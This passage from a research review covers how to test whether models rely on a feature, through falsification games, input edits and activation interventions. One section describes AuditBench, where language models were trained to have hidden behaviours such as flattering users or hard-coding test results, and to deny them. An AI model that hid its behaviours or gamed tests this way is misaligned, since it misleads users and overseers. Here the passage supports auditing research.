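A proposer that revises its guesses also needs to look for evidence against them. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game that psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to find the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and hearing whether they fit. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, but the rule in Wason's study was that the numbers increase. Proposing 1, 5, 6 would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

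Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven model configurations up to 45 turns per game. Most of the triples the models tested fitted their current guess. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B tested about one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted it, and it found 41% of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, tested about two contradicting triples for every three that fitted, and it found 73%. Configurations that tested more contradicting triples generally found more rules. But contradicting tests can't be the whole explanation, since switching on reasoning made all three Qwen3 models find more rules while testing fewer contradicting triples.

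Advice designed for people helped some of the models. One prompt told them to try a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and another asked them to find the hidden rule and its complement together. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but their detailed results show that these averages cover only the six configurations with reasoning. For the five without reasoning, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

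Testing a guess with triples that fit it isn't always a mistake. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) draws on a 1987 analysis by Klayman and Ha, who showed that the right way to test a guess depends on how it relates to the hidden rule. If the guess is too broad, a triple that fits it can disprove it by breaking the rule. If the guess is too narrow, every triple that fits it also fits the rule, so only a triple that contradicts the guess can disprove it.

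In a bias search, paired edits guard against one form of this problem by ruling out candidates whose edits don't change the model's decisions, but they don't reveal when a description is too narrow. Suppose a hiring model favours anyone whose name suggests an ethnic minority, and the proposer describes the feature as "names associated with Black people". Tests of that description will succeed however many résumés the search uses. To find the broader preference, someone has to test names the description excludes, such as Vietnamese or Indian ones. The follow-up on Spanish fluency was a test of this kind.

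Language models may also tend to propose simple hypotheses. When DiscoPER did not review its earlier findings, 92% of its hypotheses had the form "X is higher than Y", and none concerned an interaction between two variables. When it did review them, simple comparisons fell to 69% and interactions rose to 2%. A bias search with the same tendency could easily miss that a model penalises casual language only when the applicant has a foreign name.

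### A bias or a legitimate reason?

Once a search has found a feature, someone still has to decide whether the model should use it. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this decision to the user of their pipeline. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches vision-language models for unexpected associations. It also doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant, and states that it can't replace human judgement when the stakes are high.

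Statistics can't show whether a feature is a shortcut or a legitimate reason for a label, because the two can look exactly the same. In two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found words that predicted the label with average odds ratios of about 5, larger than those for most of its MNLI rules. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that reviewers express their opinions through words like these, so a model has to use them to do the task. Distinguishing them from a shortcut such as word overlap requires understanding the task.

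Unusual behaviour isn't a reliable sign of a fault. Some methods for medical images look for cases where a model reasons unusually. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that such a case may be rare but clinically valid, so a domain expert often has to inspect it. Adebayo and colleagues likewise write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. They mention a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. If a hospital used one scanner mainly for emergency patients, the scanner type would help predict fractures there, but the network could make errors at a hospital that used its scanners differently.

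Several searches use prompts that steer a language model towards features that shouldn't matter to the task, which partly decides which features are legitimate before the search begins. This relies on the model's own judgment of relevance, so the search may never test a feature that the model wrongly classifies as legitimate.

A more capable model could make these decisions better, but it would still need to know what the user wants. Fluency in Spanish raised QwQ-32B's interview rate by 4 percentage points for a software job. An employer whose staff never use Spanish might call that a bias, but the same preference would be sensible for a job answering calls from Spanish-speaking customers, even if the edits, flipped decisions and p-value were identical.

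## What shows that a model really uses a feature

Whether a preference for Spanish speakers is sensible matters to an employer only if the model really has that preference. Researchers use six kinds of evidence to support the claim that a model relies on a feature: correlations in data, predictions of the model's choices, edited inputs, changes to internal activations, the recovery of planted biases, and better performance after suppressing the feature.

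### A judge that seems to prefer long answers

Suppose an LLM judge seems to prefer long answers. The table gives an invented result of each kind for this judge.

| Evidence | Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in data | People chose the longer answer in 62% of the training pairs | The judge could have learned to prefer length | Whether it did |
| Prediction of choices | The judge chooses the longer answer in 64% of pairs | Length helps to predict its choices | Whether it responds to something that long answers tend to have |
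| Edited inputs | Lengthening an answer makes it win 9 points more often | Something in the edit changes the choice | Whether that is length or a side effect |
| Changes to activations | Moving the hidden state along a "length" direction changes the choice | The judge can respond to this direction | Whether it does so on ordinary text |
| Planted bias | A search finds the preference in a judge trained to have it | The search can find such a preference | Whether the original judge has it |
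| Suppression | After training that discourages long answers, the judge agrees with people more often | The training helps | Whether it helps by removing a length preference |

A judge that ignores length and always chooses the more complete answer could produce the same first two results if the longer answer is the more complete one in 64% of pairs.

Much of the work on describing internal features also tests only prediction. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists twelve studies that test a description by predicting when a feature is active, and three that test it by changing the feature and observing the output. The description "long answers" could perfectly predict when the feature is active even if the feature had no effect on the judge's choices.

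Recovering a planted bias is evidence about the search method. It mainly makes a negative result more informative, because it shows that the search would probably have found a length preference if the model had one.

Edited inputs come closest to the definition of reliance, but how much they prove depends on whether everything except the feature stayed fixed.

### What an edit changes besides its target

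Length is a good example of how hard this can be. In the hiring task of Arcuschin and colleagues, one edit made a long version of a résumé by adding three bullet points to each job and a short version by reducing each job to a sentence. The team read 40 pairs from this edit and a similar one line by line. The long versions gained 133 lines about duties and 58 about measurable achievements, but they were only 4.9% longer than the originals on average. The short versions were 34.9% shorter and had lost many of the candidate's real achievements. Nearly nine tenths of the difference in length therefore came from cutting, and a model might have preferred the long version because of the information missing from the short one, not because of its length.

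Padding an answer with repetition lengthens it without adding information, but the repetition may also lower the judge's score. If this cancels out the effect of length, the padded answer will score no higher than the original, and the test will miss the preference for length. A better test lengthens answers in several ways, such as repetition, wordier phrasing and true but irrelevant details. These have different side effects, so if they all raise the score, the judge is probably responding to length. The gender results in hiring have this kind of support, because several different edits produced the same bias.

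Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to remove features that their edits couldn't isolate. It rated the isolation in up to 100 pairs per feature on a scale from 1 to 5, and a feature passed if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 candidate features (42%), including 65% of those for hiring, 27% for admissions and 20% for loans. All three features for résumé length or wordiness failed. School prestige also failed, because some edits replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the degree level. Listing pronouns after a name passed easily, since nothing else in the résumé changed.

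Some side effects can still get through the check, because a feature can pass with low ratings on up to a quarter of its pairs. If side effects shifted the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points in that quarter, they would add 2.5 percentage points to the measured effect, which is about the size of several of the reported biases. The ratings are also only roughly reliable. A member of the team rated 75 pairs by hand and came within one point of GPT-5.2's rating on 80% of them. Random ratings would be that close about half the time, and one point is the difference between an acceptable 4 and an unacceptable 3.

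Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 UNMASK edits. After editing, the label was no longer correct for one of 50 online comments and five of 50 inference pairs, and two edits failed to remove the feature. The five inference-pair failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and a lenient reviewer might have accepted them all.

Even so, a 10% failure rate could matter, because the measured effects are fairly small. Suppose 10% of the edits turn an entailment into a neutral pair, and BERT correctly lowers its probability of entailment from 0.9 to 0.1 on those pairs. The average probability would fall by 8 points even if BERT didn't rely on the feature, and UNMASK's threshold is only 3 points. The real failures were subtler, so their effect was probably smaller. The shifts of 11 to 15 points for word overlap are too large for failed edits to explain, but the shifts of about 7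 points for some of the contradiction rules are less certain evidence that BERT relies on those features. The audit covered only five edits per feature, so it can't show which features had the most failures.

### Features removed together

When several of UNMASK's rules are true for the same input, GPT-4o tries to remove all the corresponding features in one edit. UNMASK then credits the whole shift in the model's prediction to each rule that the edit made false. For example, a hypothesis made up of words from the premise can satisfy all three overlap rules. If removing the three features together lowers the probability of entailment from 0.90 to 0.70, one feature could account for all 20 points, or the three could account for 12, 5 and 3. None can account for more than 20, so Ravuru and Srivastava call the shift an upper limit for each feature.

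The limit holds only if the features change the probability in the same direction. If one feature raises the probability by 25 points and another lowers it by 5, removing both lowers it by 20, which is less than removing the first alone. Features can also be redundant. If either of two features is enough to produce the model's answer, removing one changes nothing but removing both changes a lot, so no single number describes what each contributes.

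For the online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried removing one feature while keeping the others. In one training run, earlier edits that removed interjections along with any other features had lowered the probability of toxicity BERT predicted by 24 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068), so much of the 24-point drop may have come from removing insults or group names in the same comments. The other nine features passed both tests.

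### Sentiment words and their meaning

Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews to check that their edit test can also reject features. They trained BERT on SST-2 (short extracts) and on IMDB (full reviews). For each dataset, UNMASK selected ten rules based on lists of words or phrases, such as whether the review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". Five SST-2 rules and eight IMDB rules occurred often enough to test, and none of the 13 counted as used. The average shifts were 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 points for IMDB.

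Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, and conclude that BERT has learned to ignore the words as surface cues. But a good classifier should respond to words that express the sentiment.

A better explanation is that the edits had to keep the sentiment. Replacing "superb" with "magnificent" in "a superb film" does this, but deleting "superb" might leave nothing positive.

Suppose a crude classifier adds 2 points for each word of praise, such as "superb" or "magnificent", and subtracts 2 for each word like "awful". Its score is 2 both before and after the edit, so by this test it doesn't use the word "superb", although it uses nothing except such words. The test can show whether a model depends on particular words, but not whether it depends on their meaning. Testing for meaning would require changing "superb" to "awful", as the human editors of CEBaB did with opinions about food, and checking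 that the answer changes too.

The same design can detect when a model depends on particular words, as it did for insults in toxic comments. BERT seems to identify praise in many forms but abuse mainly by the words used, although some of the edits may also have made the comments milder.

The test works best for features that can vary without changing the right answer. Word overlap is one, since a writer can replace the shared words with synonyms and the premise will still entail the hypothesis. Length almost meets this condition too.

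### Searching for biases that researchers have planted

Researchers can test a search method by planting biases in a model, because they then know what it should find. When Arcuschin and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline got 74 of 80 cases right. It detected 85% of the secret biases and filtered out all those that the model stated openly.

The edit test detected every secret bias, including the six that the full pipeline missed. In those six cases, the edits changed the model's decisions significantly, but the pipeline dropped the features because GPT-5-mini wrongly judged that the model's reasoning cited them. This error was especially likely for ethnicity and religion.

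Planting each bias in both directions also provided a control. A side effect of an edit, such as making the text more fluent, should push decisions the same way whichever group the model favours. The pipeline identified the right direction for every bias it detected, so the planted preference must have outweighed any side effects.

These biases were much easier to detect than natural ones, though. The hidden instructions told the model to "always" approve one group and "always" reject the other, whereas the natural biases in the main results shifted decisions by at most 6 points. All 80 cases contained a bias, so the test can't measure how often the pipeline reports one that doesn't exist.

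*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted behaviours through training instead of a prompt. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each copy learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. With four training combinations for each behaviour, this produced 56 models.

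In each run, an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, used one tool to question one model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text.

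Tools that examined the target's activations helped less and mainly worked on models trained on documents. SAEs provided little benefit overall, but for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 by pointing it towards questions about AI policy. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, SAE features about programming problems also gave the agent a relevant clue, but it still asked only general questions about code.

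The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger version.

Most of the 14 behaviours are general habits that don't depend on a particular feature of the input. One exception is giving only positive feedback to users who work at the AI company Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and no activation tool helped. On two of the models, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the target model write the user's messages, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The tool probably worked because the model had memorised such users during its narrow training. It might not reveal a shortcut learned from millions of ordinary texts. Sheshadri and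 colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

A planted behaviour also has to be present before a tool can find it, so if a model barely shows the behaviour, a tool that reports nothing may be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models, with criteria set in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over an ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the untrained model did, but that is a much weaker requirement.

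### When suppressing a feature helps

If a judge agrees with people more often after training that discourages long answers, length may have been the problem, but the improvement could also come from other things the training changed. For example, when He and colleagues retrained a reward model on biases they had discovered, ordinary training pairs alone produced most of the improvement on one benchmark.

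Ravuru and Srivastava also debiased the IMDB film-review classifier on eight word rules that had failed the edit test. Most methods barely changed its accuracy on IMDB, but retraining the last layer raised accuracy on SST-2 from 87.8% to 89.0%, and another method raised it on a set of tweets from 79.0% to 80.1%. These gains may be chance, since they come from a single training run, several methods were tried on three outside datasets, and other results got worse. Because gains of about a point appeared even with rules that had failed the edit test, a gain of that size is poor evidence that the model had used the features.

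Larger gains can also have other causes. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer on CivilComments data in which all the groups for each rule were the same size, so toxic and harmless comments were equally common. This balance alone may make a classifier catch more toxic comments, whichever features define the groups. A control that balanced only the labels would show how much the features add.

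A failed correction is equally hard to interpret. Retraining BERT's last layer on MNLI did not improve its results on HANS, although the edits had shown that BERT relies on word overlap.

The pattern of gains and losses can be more informative than the average. A model that stops using a shortcut should improve where the shortcut misled it and may get worse where the shortcut helped. This happened when Marks and colleagues removed gender features from their profession classifier. After such a change, the judge should choose better when the shorter answer is better, and perhaps slightly worse when the longer answer is better.

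### Putting a model into states it never reaches

Changing activations avoids the problem of rewriting text, but it can also affect more than its target. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar hidden states into concepts, removed a concept's main direction from the last layer and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The change was 0.73 for RoBERTa on news topics and only 0.03 for Llama-2-7B. A large change at this layer is hard to interpret because RoBERTa's vectors are already close to its final answer. Removing the direction may remove the answer itself, without showing which feature of the text led to it.

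The two kinds of test gave very different results on the film reviews. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's hidden states associated with the eight unused word rules, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure probably removed much of BERT's information about sentiment in general, whereas the edits had replaced individual words and kept their meaning.

Another objection is that the changed activations may never occur when the model reads ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction,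 produced vectors that differed measurably from natural ones.

They use a small network to show why this can matter. Four numbers feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the units sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average A vector minus the average B vector.

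| Vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The change works both times, but the first B becomes an A only through u₃, which is zero for every natural vector. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the change had activated the network's usual way of recognising an A.

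AuditBench may contain a practical example. One tool added a direction for honesty to the target model's activations, and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Grant and colleagues don't think the problem invalidates such experiments. Some changes have no effect on later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Whether an unnatural state matters also depends on what the experiment is used to claim. The toy experiment correctly shows that the direction can change the answer, and is misleading only about how the network normally reaches it.

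One safeguard is to move the changed vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in the toy network. The answer for the first B then returns to B, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the unnatural state had caused the switch. However, the second B moves to the same point and also loses its answer A, even though it had produced that answer using u₁, as a natural A does. The mixture is itself a vector that the network never produces, so this safeguard can also reject a real mechanism.

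Another remedy is to train the intervention to produce vectors close to natural ones. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between the changed and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. It also reduced the distance in a language model with 7 billion parameters without making the interventions less accurate. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and that they have no general way to tell which departures from natural vectors are harmful.

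Researchers can also combine internal changes with edits to the input, since the two have different weaknesses. Karvonen and Marks edited the college names on résumés and moved the model's activations to the midpoint between two racial groups. The names could signal more than race, and the midpoint could have put the model into an unnatural state, although it is probably close to how the model represents a résumé with no sign of race. But the internal change reduced the effect of the edit, which would be an unlikely coincidence if race had played no part in that effect.
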